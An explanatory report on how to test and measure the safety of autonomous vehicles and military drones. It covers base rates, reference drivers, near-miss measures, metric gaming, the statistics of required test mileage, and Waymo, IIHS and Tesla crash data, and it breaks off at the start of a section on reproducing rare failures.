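A good outcome doesn't prove that the decision was good. The delivery car might pull out from behind a van without a clear view and happen to meet no traffic. *Trustworthy Autonomy* (Porter, McAnally and colleagues, 2020), an Institute for Defense Analyses study, separates a system's decisions about its goals, its current situation and its next action. Decisions about the next action are the simplest to score, because if the system has a sensible goal and an accurate picture of the scene, testers can check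 whether it reached the goal.

A system that scores well at interpreting scenes in a test can still raise mostly false alarms in use if the hazard it detects is rare. Porter and colleagues give the example of a machine that goes ahead of soldiers and declares whether a route is free of mines. In a test on 100 mined and 100 clear routes, it raises the alarm on 99 of the mined routes and passes 95 of the clear ones, so it is right 97% of the time. On 1,000 real routes, of which 100 have mines, the same rates would produce 99 correct alarms and 45 false ones, so only 69% of alarms would be right. If only 10 of the 1,000 routes had mines, that figure would fall to 17%.

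False alarms make up a larger share of the machine's alarms in the field than in the test because mines are rarer there, not because the machine performs worse. Its "clear" results remain dependable. When one route in ten is mined, only about one in 856 of the routes it marks clear has mines. An evaluator should report how often each kind of result is correct at the proportion of mined routes expected in use, or across a range of proportions if the expected one is unknown.

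Accuracy scores also give every error the same weight, but Porter and colleagues point out that on most missions it is much worse to label an ally as an enemy than to get a person's sex wrong. Testers also need to know the correct answer to score a report. If a drone reports a tank among some trees at 13:09, they can check it only if they recorded where every tank on the range was at that minute.

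Some errors can be reduced only by increasing others. *Assessing the Quality of Decision-making by Autonomous Systems* (Sparrow, Tate and colleagues, 2018), a study from the same institute, illustrates this with a radar that detects objects by their movement. If it misses fast vehicles, there is a fault that engineers should fix. With slow vehicles, a stricter setting reduces false alarms but misses more real targets. A stationary object may be indistinguishable from its background at any setting. The study suggests that Tesla's driver-assistance system was probably working as intended when two cars using it ran into stationary fire engines. The system ignored stationary radar returns, because braking for all of them would have caused constant false stops, and left such obstacles to the driver. Testers who report only misses or only false alarms hide this trade-off.

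### Comparison with a reference driver

Evaluators can also compare the system with a model of a competent human driver in the same situation. United Nations Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, defines such a driver. When another car cuts in, the driver takes 0.4 seconds to assess the danger and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. The brakes then take 0.6 seconds to reach full deceleration, about 7.6 m/s². If the gap is closing at 10 m/s, this driver needs about 21 metres to avoid a collision. The model driver would therefore also hit a car that cut in 15 metres ahead, but a system that hits one that cut in 30 metres ahead has done worse than the model.

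Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, published a comparison of this kind in 2022. In simulations of fatal crashes from Arizona, a model of an attentive driver avoided 62.5% of the collisions initiated by another road user, and Waymo's software avoided 75%. Waymo built both the software and the driver model, so an independent evaluator would want to repeat the comparison.

How demanding the comparison is depends on which human driver is chosen. An average over all drivers includes drunk and exhausted ones, whereas the UN's driver is always alert. The comparison also starts only when the danger appears, so a car gets no credit for having already slowed down because the next lane was ending.

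Porter and colleagues explain why human tests are only a starting point for testing machines. A driving test can be short because testers can assume that a sixteen-year-old has eyesight, reflexes and a wish to stay alive, all already tested through years of ordinary life, but they can't assume any of this about software.

### Recording what the system perceived and planned

Sparrow and colleagues set out how testers could use a record of the system's internal states to tell a bad decision from bad information. Testers would compare the system's model of the world with the facts, then compare its plan with the model. If the model shows an empty road where a person is standing, the system misperceived or misinterpreted the scene. If the model is right and the plan still conflicts with the mission's goals, the system chose badly. A model can also be accurate but incomplete. For example, a car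 that measures how well its wheels grip may brake badly on ice because nobody designed it to account for temperature.

In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman who was crossing a road in Arizona at night. Before the investigation was over, Sparrow and colleagues listed several possible explanations, each of which calls for a different repair. The car might have classified her as something harmless, such as a plastic bag, or misjudged her position. It might have predicted that she would be out of the way in time. Or it might have detected the hazard and left the response to the safety driver, because so many such detections were false alarms.

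The National Transportation Safety Board's final report, in 2019, found more than one of these faults, none of which would have shown up in a count of disengagements or crashes. The car detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path correctly. When it determined that a crash was imminent, its design prevented emergency braking and relied on the driver, who wasn't watching the road.

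Porter and colleagues want recording equipment built into every such system from the start. It should store at least the sensor inputs and the system's actions, and preferably the steps between them. Notes taken by human observers can't replace these recordings, because two encounters that an observer would describe in the same words can differ in ways that change the software's response.

What testers should record depends on the system's design. They can store the output of each program if separate programs detect objects, predict their movements and plan a route. If a single neural network turns camera images into steering commands, it is unclear which of its internal values are worth recording. The logs also need protection, because an adversary could read them to work out how the system makes decisions, or alter them to corrupt its later training and evaluation.

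A log with poor labels is of limited use. The Robot Report published the causes that Waymo gave for 63 disengagements. Waymo attributed 16 to perception and 5 to wrong predictions about other road users. The largest group, 19, was labeled "unwanted maneuver", which describes what the car did but not why.

California requires a test car to store sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision, and the company must keep that data for three years. State regulators may also ask for other data, including the commands the software issued and video marked with the objects it was tracking. The storage rule applies only to collisions, so a near miss may leave no such record unless the company chooses to keep one.

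### Near misses

Crashes are rare, so testers also use *surrogate safety measures*, which show how close an event came to a collision. The most common is *time to collision*, the gap between two road users divided by their closing speed. If the delivery car is 20 metres from a stopped van and approaching at 10 m/s, the time to collision is 20 ÷ 10 = 2 seconds. Testers calculate it many times a second and usually keep the lowest value. They often treat anything below about 1.5 seconds as a serious conflict.

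The calculation assumes that neither party changes speed or direction, and situations with the same time to collision can differ greatly in danger. To stop short of the van, the car must brake fairly gently, at 2.5 m/s². At 30 m/s and a distance of 60 metres, the time to collision is again 2 seconds, but the car must brake at 7.5 m/s², close to the limit of ordinary tyres on a dry road. Both figures assume that the brakes work immediately. In the first case, the UN's model driver, who needs 21 metres to stop, would hit the van at about 4 m/s.

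Time to collision is undefined when two road users are not on a collision course, as when a pedestrian clears the car's path just before it arrives. Testers then use *post-encroachment time*, the interval between one road user leaving a spot and the other reaching it. If the pedestrian steps out of the lane at 4.0 seconds on the recording and the car passes the same spot at 5.2, the post-encroachment time is 1.2 seconds. Calculating it requires no assumption about future speeds, but it misses any conflict that ends with one party stopping. A car that brakes violently and stops just short of the pedestrian may have no post-encroachment time, or a misleadingly long one if it waits before driving on.

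California now collects reports of hard braking, which would catch that event on a fast road but not on a street with a 25 mph limit, where pedestrians are more common. Each report gives the gap and the closing speed when the braking was triggered, so anyone with the data can calculate the time to collision. It also gives the type of object, with "no recognized object" as an option, which helps identify cars that brake unnecessarily. The reports omit the worst case, in which a car doesn't brake because it fails to notice a pedestrian.

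Evidence from human drivers suggests that near misses predict crashes, though loosely. The 100-Car Study, which recorded ordinary American drivers for about a year, captured 69 crashes and 761 near crashes. Feng Guo and colleagues analysed these data in 2010 and found that the two rose and fell together. Adding near crashes gave more precise estimates of how much various factors raise crash risk, but biased those estimates downwards. In a 2008 report for the US Federal Highway Administration, Douglas Gettman and colleagues simulated traffic at 83 junctions with traffic lights and compared the simulated conflicts with real crash records. The conflicts accounted for about 41% of the variation in crashes between junctions, while a formula using only traffic volume accounted for 68%. Part of this gap may be due to the simulation rather than to near misses themselves.

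The relationship between near misses and crashes is less certain to hold for autonomous systems. A car that reacts in a tenth of a second can follow others more closely than a person could at the same risk, and so get many alarming scores. Another car may drive for months with hardly a near miss, then hit a type of vehicle that its cameras can't recognize. Near misses are useful for finding junctions and manoeuvres that need attention, but using them as a substitute for crash rates requires new evidence for each kind of system.

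### Supervisors and human-machine teams

Tests of a supervisor and machine together need measures for both. For the supervisor, Sparrow and colleagues list trust, reliance, complacency, workload and awareness of the situation. Researchers usually measure workload with questionnaires. To measure awareness, they may pause a simulation and ask the supervisor where things are and what will happen next. For the machine, testers can check how accurately it interprets what the supervisor is doing and whether it gives information clearly and at the right time.

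High trust in an autonomous system is good only if the system is reliable, so evaluations should report how often people reject its bad advice as well as how often they accept its good advice. Suppose a remote assistant accepts 95 of a car's 100 proposed routes, and testers find that 10 of the routes were bad and the assistant accepted 8 of those. The assistant accepted 87 of the 90 good routes but rejected only 2 of the 10 bad ones, which the overall acceptance rate of 95% doesn't show.

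Giving people more information doesn't always help. Sparrow and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants guided a convoy of robotic vehicles with help from a planning program, RoboLeader. One group learned only that the program recommended a new route. A second group also learned the reason, such as dense fog, and a third learned both the reason and how old the information was. The teams did best with the recommendation and the reason. Adding the information's age led to overload and too much reliance on the program.

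The crucial measure for safety is often time. Scheidt compares how long a fault takes to cause a failure with how long a person needs to resolve it. If a steering fault puts the car into oncoming traffic within two seconds and a distracted driver needs five seconds to take over, the driver can't guard against that fault, however well trained. Sparrow and colleagues draw a similar lesson from the Uber and Tesla crashes, because people are poor at staying alert for long periods with nothing to do.

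These measures work best for comparing designs in one setting. Sparrow and colleagues found no theory for judging the quality of decisions independently of a particular scenario. In 2025, the Department of Defense still described measures of human-machine teams as neither comprehensive nor mature.

### Mission success

Commanders and depot managers care most about whether the job got done. A depot, for example, can measure the share of parcels that arrive on time, undamaged and without a traffic offence. This measure covers everything that matters to the user, but it also depends on traffic jams, bad addresses and luck, so it is a poor guide to the quality of any single decision. It is especially weak for judging how a system sets its own goals, because many later decisions also affect the outcome.

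Porter and colleagues recommend measuring progress during a task, as American football statisticians record the yards gained on each play as well as who won. For the delivery car, testers could record the expected delay after each choice of route, or how many parcels it could still deliver before its battery ran down. Because these figures vary continuously, testers need fewer trials to detect a difference between two systems than if they counted only successes and failures. However, such measures can reward the wrong behaviour. For example, a car that always takes the quickest next delivery may strand itself far from its final delivery.

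Experts can judge a system's reasoning when numerical metrics are inadequate. Military instructors ask trainees to explain questionable tactical decisions because the explanation shows whether they would handle a different situation well. Testers can do the same with a machine only if they can inspect its reasons or have an accurate model of how it sets goals.

Porter and colleagues also propose measuring how quickly developers can teach a system a new behaviour. Testers could give each developer the same data, money and time, then test the new behaviour and check that the system's existing skills haven't deteriorated. For a drone whose opponents keep changing tactics, the speed of teaching may matter more than a small lead in current performance.

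### Choosing metrics and preventing their misuse

Some measures describe the development process instead of the machine. *Measuring and Influencing Trustworthiness of AI Enabled Systems* (Pomales and Charnetzki, 2025) proposes a checklist for US military programmes that covers, for instance, whether a team has defined the limits of the hardware. Testers test up to those limits if they are defined, and otherwise test until something fails. This is a sensible way to plan tests, but a team could satisfy the whole checklist and still build a vehicle that drives badly.

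The choice of metric should follow from the decision that somebody has to make.

| Decision | Useful metrics | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Which handovers and safe stops to test | Automation level and operating conditions | Treating a higher level as better driving |
| Whether new software needs less help than the old | Disengagements on the same routes, with a review of each | New routes or new instructions to safety drivers |
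| How many remote assistants to employ | Requests per hour, time per request, busiest periods | Averages, and cars that fail to ask |
| Which component to repair | Internal logs compared with recorded facts | Labels that describe the event and not its cause |
| Which junctions or manoeuvres to investigate | Time to collision, post-encroachment time, hard braking | Dangers that the system never detected |
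| Whether a supervisor counts as a safeguard | Time to take over, share of bad advice rejected | High trust in an unreliable machine |
| Whether to put the system into service | Mission success, comparison with a reference driver, crash rates | Test conditions that are easier than real use |

Once a contract or a permit depends on a metric, developers have a reason to improve the number by any means available. Porter and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target, and note that winners of AI competitions have often failed to repeat their success on other tasks. Machine learning makes the problem worse because training consists of optimizing a score.

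California's braking rule shows how this might happen. A car 20 metres from an obstacle and closing at 15 m/s needs to brake at about 5.6 m/s² to stop in time. If its developers had capped its braking at 5 m/s² to avoid filing reports, it would hit the obstacle at 5 m/s, or 18 km/h. The developers would then have to report a collision, so the state is right to collect both braking and collision figures. A developer who tuned the car to brake gently and pass closer to pedestrians would be harder to catch.

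Porter and colleagues recommend test data that developers never see, several measures for each aspect of performance, varied test sites and secrecy about the exact scoring. Developers would still know the mission and what counts as success. Secret scoring suits a military competition better than a public regulation, where companies can reasonably insist on knowing the limits they must meet. Porter and colleagues also want experts to judge the mission as a whole, which is harder to game than a list of numbers but also harder to write into a contract.

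## Failure rates and how much testing they require

Crash rates are harder to manipulate than most metrics, but measuring them takes a great deal of driving. Fatal crashes are so rare that a small test fleet could run for years without one and still be more dangerous than the average driver. Testers therefore need to calculate how much failure-free use a safety claim requires before they start testing.

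### The rule of three

Suppose a car fails on average F times per mile, and each mile independently carries the same small risk. The chance of driving one mile without a failure is 1 − F, and the chance of driving n miles without one is (1 − F)ⁿ. When F is small, this is almost exactly e^(−Fn), where Fn is the expected number of failures over n miles.

To claim with 95% confidence that a car's failure rate is below F, testers need it to drive a distance n that a car with failure rate F would have only a 5% chance of completing without a failure. Setting that chance, e^(−Fn), to 0.05 gives Fn = 2.996, so the distance needed is about 3 divided by F. A car that just misses the standard would still pass about one time in twenty. The probability that a car that passed is safe also depends on how safe it was likely to be before the test, so it is not simply 95%.

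Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied this rule to road deaths in the RAND study *Driving to Safety*. Americans suffered 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, so a car would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that it was no worse. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years. One death during the test would raise the required distance to about 435 million miles, and two would raise it to about 580 million.

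A defence team usually counts missions instead of miles. If a drone completes 95% of its missions, its chance of 58 successes in a row is 0.95⁵⁸, or 5.1%, and its chance of 59 is 4.8%. So 59 straight successes support a claim of at least 95% reliability with 95% confidence. At the same confidence, a claim of at least 99% reliability requires 299 straight successes. Ten straight successes, which may be all a programme can afford, support a claim of only 74%.

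A strict test also rejects some good systems. A drone that succeeds on 99% of missions has only a 55% chance of completing 59 missions without a failure. If the testers plan 93 missions and allow one failure, they can make the same claim with 95% confidence, and the good drone's chance of passing rises to 76%. They have to choose the plan in advance, because extending the test after each failure until the results look good reduces the confidence below 95%.

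The calculation assumes that the missions are a fair sample of those the drone will fly. Fifty-nine flights along one route in calm weather support a claim only about that route in calm weather. The calculation also assumes that failures are independent, which is doubtful for a fleet running identical software. One fault, such as misreading traffic lights that have lost power, can affect hundreds of cars on the same evening. When failures cluster in this way, the true uncertainty is larger than the formula gives.

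### Proving an improvement over human drivers

It takes much more driving to show that an autonomous car is somewhat safer than human drivers. In 9.2 billion miles, human drivers would cause about 100 deaths, and chance would commonly move that total by about 10 in either direction. An autonomous car that was 20% safer would cause about 80, which is far enough from 100 to be noticeable. In a tenth of that distance, the totals would be about 10 and 8, and chance would easily hide the difference.

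Kalra and Paddock's formula for the required test distance is λ × ((1.645 + 0.842) ÷ (H − λ))², where H is the human rate and λ is the car's true rate. The 1.645 limits the risk of wrongly declaring the car safer to 5%, and the 0.842 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real improvement. For a car that is 20% safer, the required distance is 11 billion miles. Omitting the 0.842 reduces it to 5 billion miles, but the trial then has only a 50% chance of detecting the improvement.

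| Claim, with 95% confidence | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77) | Reported crashes (190) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate is no higher than the human one, given a perfect record | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The estimated rate is within 20% of the true one | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| The rate is lower than the human one, for a car that is 20% better | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

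Proving a smaller improvement takes much more driving. Kalra and Paddock calculate that showing a car is 5% safer than human drivers would take 215 billion miles, or nearly 10,000 years for their fleet of 100 cars.

Kalra and Paddock's formula gives too few miles for very safe cars. For a car that cuts deaths by 80%, it gives 177 million miles, while exact counting gives about 580 million and even a perfect record requires 275 million. The error comes from using the normal distribution, which they recommend only where testers expect more than 30 failures. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) makes the same objection to estimates from RAND, Mobileye and Volvo, which ranged from 5 to 30 billion miles, and proposes a method designed for between zero and ten fatal crashes.

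That distance seemed impractical in 2016. *Waymo achieves 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than humans over 220 million miles* (Alvarez, 2026) reports that Waymo's driverless taxis now cover more than 4 million miles a week. At that rate, they drive as far in six weeks as Kalra and Paddock's hypothetical fleet would in a year. But the taxis drive those miles after release, with paying passengers, so Kalra and Paddock's main conclusion still holds that developers cannot test-drive enough before release to prove their cars are safe as measured by deaths.

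Developers usually have other evidence about a car's safety by the time it reaches the road. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, one contributor objects that the RAND calculation ignores everything known about a car except its mileage. He and his colleagues instead ask how much the driving adds to people's existing confidence in the car.

Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 90% chance that a car causes deaths at a tenth of the human rate, and a 10% chance that a hidden flaw makes it twice as deadly as a human driver. A flawed car would have an 11% chance of driving 100 million miles without a death, and a good one would have a 90% chance. After such a record, the evaluator should lower the probability of a flaw from 10% to 1.4%. An evaluator who started at 50% would still be at 11%. This method can save a lot of driving, but the initial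 confidence needs a basis, and developers have an interest in setting it high. Another way to reduce the distance is accelerated simulation, which makes rare dangers more frequent and then corrects the results for that increase.

### What a software update does to old miles

These calculations assume that the system under test stays the same. Suppose engineers change the drone's software after the 40th of its 59 successful missions. The old version has 40 successes, enough to claim 93% reliability, and the new one has 19, enough for 85%. The team can claim 95% only by showing that the two versions are equivalent for this purpose.

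A company that released new software every week and drove 4 million miles a week on the road could show very little about the death rate of any single version. Even a week without a failure would support only a claim of fewer than 75 failures per 100 million miles, which is close to the American rate for reported injuries and about 70 times the rate for deaths.

Miles driven before the update count fully if the update leaves the car's behaviour unchanged, or improves it, in every situation that could lead to the failure in question. The hardware, streets, traffic and definition of a failure must also stay the same. These conditions never hold completely, but the contributor to the mailing list still finds it useful to assume they do, because some safety claims rest on too few miles even under that assumption.

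Whether test miles driven before a software change still count depends on what changed. If engineers alter the screen that greets passengers, and that program can't affect the driving software, they can reasonably keep all the earlier miles. The Department of Defense's guidebook recommends separating critical from noncritical code. But when a team retrains a neural network to recognize one more type of lorry, any of the network's internal values may change, which may also change how it responds to pedestrians.

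With a weaker assumption, the team can still use some of the evidence from the old version's miles. If tests show that the new version is at most twice as likely to cause a death as the old one, 275 million death-free miles in the old version support a limit of 2.18 deaths per 100 million miles for the new one, instead of 1.09. Half as many death-free miles in the new version would support the same limit. The team still has to justify the factor of two, for example by rerunning past scenarios with the new software.

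Waymo's public safety data page combines the miles from all its software releases. Waymo argues that recent miles outweigh old ones because the fleet has grown so fast, and that dividing the record would leave too few crashes in each part. It says it approves each release by a separate process and uses the pooled figures to compare the service as a whole with human driving. Researchers have similarly combined data on several manufacturers' emergency braking systems.

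Pooling is reasonable for that purpose, but it can hide a bad update. Suppose a fleet drives 200 million miles with 0.6 injury crashes per million miles, and then an update triples the rate for the next 10 million. The fleet has 120 injury crashes before the update and 18 after it, so the pooled rate rises only from 0.60 to 0.66. Looked at separately, the last 10 million miles have 18 crashes instead of the 6 expected at the old rate, a difference that is very unlikely to be due to chance. Deaths are too rare for 10 million miles to show whether their rate had changed. More frequent events, such as minor injuries and near misses, are therefore the best early warning after an update, though they predict deaths only loosely.

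### Growth curves

Engineers change a system during development to make it fail less, so testers may want to track how its failure rate changes instead of assuming it is constant. The guidebook recommends plotting major failures, minor failures, losses of control or wrong decisions over time and fitting a *reliability growth curve* to predict when the system will be good enough.

The usual curve comes from James Duane, an engineer who noticed in the 1960s that, as engineers fixed faults in several kinds of equipment, the failures followed the same pattern. The curve gives the total number of failures by time t as N(t) = λtᵝ. Failures arrive at a steady rate if β is 1, become less frequent if it is below 1, and become more frequent if it is above 1.

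Suppose a test vehicle has failed 10 times in 100 hours and β is 0.7. The average time between failures so far is 10 hours, but this includes early failures whose causes the engineers have since removed. The current failure rate is the slope of the curve, βN ÷ t = 0.7 × 10 ÷ 100 = 0.07 failures an hour. The current mean time between failures is therefore 1 ÷ 0.07, or about 14 hours.

If the trend continues to 1,000 hours, the total will reach 10 × 10⁰·⁷, or about 50 failures. The rate will then be 0.7 × 50 ÷ 1,000 = 0.035 an hour, and the mean time between failures will be about 29 hours. Ten times as much testing and repair will have only doubled that time. To reach 100 hours between failures, the team would need about 65,000 hours of testing at the same pace, or seven and a half years of testing around the clock. A manager who sees this in time can add engineers, redesign the weak component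 or lower the target.

Ten failures are too few for a firm prediction. If β is estimated at 0.7, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.34 to 1.2, so the vehicle may be improving quickly or not at all. The Department of Defense warns about poorly estimated parameters and unsuitable models, and notes that most growth models ignore changes in the environment.

Test environments often change in practice. If the delivery car moves from quiet suburbs to the city centre at 300 hours, its failures will probably jump, and a curve fitted to the suburban data will be useless for predicting them. The same happens if testers start to seek out hard cases, as they should. The car will then appear to be getting worse, even though only the tests have changed.

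Extrapolation also fails unless fixes remove some failures and add few new ones. This condition is more realistic for repairing a loose connector than for retraining a neural network. A curve that counts all failures can also show improvement while engineers remove frequent, harmless faults and leave a rare, lethal one untouched.

Testers should therefore use growth curves to plan testing, then confirm the result on a fixed version. If the team thinks it has reached an average of 29 hours between failures, it can freeze the software and run the vehicle for 3 × 29 = 87 hours. A run without failures would show with 95% confidence that the average is at least 29 hours. But a vehicle that averages exactly 29 hours would complete such a run only about one time in twenty, so the team needs a comfortable margin above the target before it starts.

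### Waymo's record in 2026

Waymo has by far the largest public record of driverless miles. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver on board, including 92 million in Phoenix, 82 million in the San Francisco Bay Area and 67 million in Los Angeles. The company compares its crashes with those expected of human drivers over the same distance in the same areas.

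| Crash outcome | Waymo crashes | Expected of human drivers | Reduction | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| An airbag deploys in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77% to 85% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79% to 85% |

The counts follow from Waymo's published percentages and differences. The intervals allow for chance in Waymo's crashes but treat the human figures as exact, which makes little difference because people have driven so many more miles. Waymo calculates that the intervals barely change once the human record exceeds 100 million miles, although Kalra and Paddock worried that an uncertain human rate would increase the distance needed. The choice of which human crashes to count can cause larger errors.

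The reductions vary by type of crash. Waymo's cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions instead of the 404 human drivers would have had, and 7 with pedestrians instead of 93. The reduction was smallest, at 48%, in rear-end crashes, which made up 88 of Waymo's 183 injury crashes.

Waymo does not yet publish a separate comparison for deaths because it considers the distance its cars have driven too short. According to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), the US insurance industry's research body, human drivers were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles on city streets, so they would have had about six over Waymo's distance. Waymo's rate would be significantly lower than that with zero or one fatal crash, but not with two, so the numbers are too small to support a strong claim.

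### The insurance institute's review

In the IIHS study *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) compared Waymo with human drivers in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin from 2021 to 2024. They started with 1,692 reports that companies filed under a federal order on crashes involving automation. They removed duplicates, events on private land, events with the car under manual control, and trivial events such as a parking barrier touching a car, which left 736 crashes. They then read each account and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the crash to the police.

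The answer was "yes" or "maybe" for 22% of them. Waymo's cars had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million miles without a human driver, or 1.28 per million miles. This is 68% lower than the rate for human drivers, which was 4.06 per million miles.

| IIHS comparison | Waymo crashes | Waymo's rate as a share of the human rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All crashes worth reporting to the police | 64 | 32% | 25% to 40% |
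| No injury | 43 | 37% | 27% to 49% |
| Non-fatal injury | 14 | 19% | 11% to 32% |
| Waymo hits the car in front | 2 | 9% | 2% to 37% |
| Another car hits Waymo from behind | 13 | 60% | 35% to 103% |
| Cyclist involved | 3 | 119% | 38% to 369% |

The results for all crashes and for injuries are strong. The cyclist result rests on only three crashes, so it is compatible with Waymo being much better or much worse than human drivers. Waymo had no fatal crashes in this period, but human drivers would be expected to have only about 1.1 over the same distance, with a one-in-three chance of having none.

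Teoh and colleagues had to rely on judgement, so either two of the three researchers agreed on each crash or all three discussed it. As a check, they looked for signs of police involvement and found them in 68% of the crashes they had marked "yes", 42% of those marked "maybe" and 16% of the rest. They counted every "maybe" against Waymo. The review's method is independent, but its mileage figures and crash accounts come from the companies.

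Results for individual cities are less certain. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), the institute's summary of the study, reports reductions of 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco. In Austin, it reports a slightly higher rate than for human drivers, but that figure comes from two crashes.

Streetsblog USA's *Report Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) suggests that the gap may be smaller in San Francisco because of differences in what people report to the police. The study's figures for crashes with injuries, which people report more consistently, support this explanation. Waymo's rate of these crashes was 76% lower than the human rate in San Francisco and 81% lower in Phoenix.

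### What insurers still want to know

The trade association NAMIC says insurers still need credible loss data on the frequency, severity and causes of crashes, and on repair costs, before they can price automated miles differently (Washington, 2026, *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments*). For example, if crashes are 68% rarer but each one costs three times as much because it breaks expensive sensors, the crash cost per mile falls by only 4%.

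The reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo studied insurance claims from 25 million miles of Waymo's driving. They found 88% fewer claims for property damage and 92% fewer for bodily injury than for human drivers in general. Compared with drivers of recent car models, the reductions were 86% and 90%. These were claims that other people made against the driver, so they don't depend on whether anyone called the police. The data cover only Waymo and leave out much of what NAMIC asks for, including the cost of repairing the autonomous car itself.

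### Tesla and the federal crash reports

For the third quarter of 2025, Tesla reported one crash per 6.36 million miles driven with Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, and gave the American average as one per 702,000 miles. A person supervises Autopilot and prevents some crashes, so the figure describes the car and driver together. Tesla counts crashes in which an airbag or another active restraint deployed, which leaves out many that people would report to the police.

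Drivers also tend to use such systems on motorways, which have fewer crashes per mile. Suppose every car has one crash per million miles on motorways and four on city streets, whether or not the system is on. If drivers do 90% of their assisted miles on motorways but 30% of their unassisted ones, there will be 1.3 crashes per million miles with the system on and 3.1 with it off. The system will appear to prevent 58% of crashes even though it prevents none. *Normalizing Crash Risk of Partially Automated Vehicles under Sparse Data* tries to correct one carmaker's quarterly figures for road type and drivers' ages.

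Tesla's cars have driven far too few miles without a human driver for their record to be compared with Waymo's. The total was about 380,000 miles in late July 2026, according to 快科技's *IIHS权威认证！Waymo自动驾驶事故率比人类低68%* (2026), a Chinese technology news report that cites the website Electrek. Human drivers at the IIHS rate would have about 1.5 police-reported crashes over that distance and a 21% chance of none, so even a record with no crashes would be weak evidence that Tesla's cars are safer than human drivers.

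The federal crash reports can't be used on their own to calculate crash rates, because they don't include miles driven. No federal rule requires companies to publish their mileage, and IIHS found that only Waymo discloses its driverless miles in usable form. Teoh and colleagues counted 41 reportable crashes involving driverless cars from Cruise, General Motors' former taxi company, but couldn't calculate a rate without the mileage. They want regulators to require companies to report mileage by month, place and type of operation. They also found that nearly all the crash descriptions had passages removed, and that companies had blanked out some entirely.

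### Choices that change the answer

The *reporting threshold* can reverse the result. Waymo's driverless cars had 372 crashes of any size in the IIHS sample, or 7.4 per million miles, which is 83% higher than the 4.06 that human drivers report to the police. Counting only the 64 crashes that a reasonable person might have reported, Waymo's rate is 68% lower than the human rate. Counting only the 25 that the researchers marked as a definite "yes", it is 88% lower. Since June 2025 the federal order has set damage thresholds closer to those for human drivers, which should make later comparisons easier.

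Human drivers also leave many crashes unreported, including about a third of those with injuries. Waymo corrects for this by raising the human injury rate, while Teoh and colleagues at IIHS removed the minor Waymo crashes that a person would not have reported. Waymo calculates 0.67 injury crashes per million miles for its own cars and 3.77 for people, and IIHS calculates 0.28 and 1.49. Both pairs give a reduction of just over 80%, but only because each counts Waymo and human crashes by the same standard. Comparing Waymo's figure for its own cars with the IIHS figure for people would give a reduction of 55%, and comparing the IIHS figure for Waymo cars with Waymo's figure for people would give 93%.

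Where the human benchmark comes from can matter even more. For San Francisco, IIHS found 1.27 human injury crashes per million miles, while Waymo uses 6.71. Correcting the IIHS figure for unreported injuries would raise it only to about 1.9. Location probably explains much of the remaining gap, since IIHS used the whole urbanized area and Waymo gives more weight to the dense districts where its cars drive most. This weighting is sensible because those streets are more dangerous for everyone, but it makes the result depend on a model that outsiders should check. Waymo publishes the mileage and crash data by district so that outsiders can check it.

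Both studies exclude motorways for autonomous cars and human drivers alike, so their results apply only to ordinary streets. On those streets, nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened where the limit was 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human crashes. Waymo also had a larger share of its crashes in the dark, 41% against 27%. Taxis may work more at night, and nobody has published the mileage by hour, so this doesn't show that Waymo's cars drive badly at night.

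It is easy to compare crash rates that use different units without noticing. In official statistics, a collision between two human drivers counts as one crash but two crashed vehicles. A company counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so its record is comparable only with the rate of crashed vehicles. In 2022, Americans had 3.3 crashed vehicles and 1.9 reported crashes per million miles.

Developers can also make their cars look safer than they are by comparing only the crashes their cars caused with all human crashes. The IIHS researchers judged that Waymo's car was, or may have been, the main contributor to only 10 of its 64 crashes. Comparing those 10 with all human crashes would suggest a reduction of 95%, but many of the human drivers were not at fault either. A post to *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* lists this among the ways to skew a baseline, along with counting only paid insurance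 claims. Including every crash avoids arguments about blame, and also reveals when a car brakes so oddly that others keep running into it.

Empty cars lower the injury rate because they have no occupants who could be injured. Of the 64 Waymo cars in the IIHS comparison, 31 had no one inside. Of the crashes involving empty cars, 19% were recorded as worse than property damage, compared with 45% for occupied cars. Waymo replies that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is on board, and that crashes in which airbags deploy have fallen by about as much as crashes with injuries. This is a good reason to think that empty cars explain only a small part of the difference.

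The average for all human drivers, including drunk and distracted ones, is the right benchmark for judging whether replacing today's drivers with Waymo's cars would reduce crashes. But Teoh and colleagues say that beating this average is not enough to call a car "safe".

A good average can hide danger concentrated in particular groups or situations. For example, a car can be safer overall but shift risk from its passengers to pedestrians. In October 2023, another vehicle threw a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise taxi in San Francisco. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then dragged her along the road as it tried to pull over. A crash rate would not have revealed that the software could respond to a person under the car by pulling over. Cruise ended its driverless operations that month.

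## Reproducing a rare failure

Engineers can learn from a crash rate that a fleet has a problem, but not what to repair. To fix the problem, they have to reproduce a particular failure under controlled conditions, find its cause and check that the repair works. A failure that occurs on one trip in ten thousand may not recur in their tests.

### From field report to regression test

Suppose the delivery car stops for the worker at the roadworks, waits six seconds, and then drives past the raised stop sign. The worker jumps out of the way and complains to the depot.

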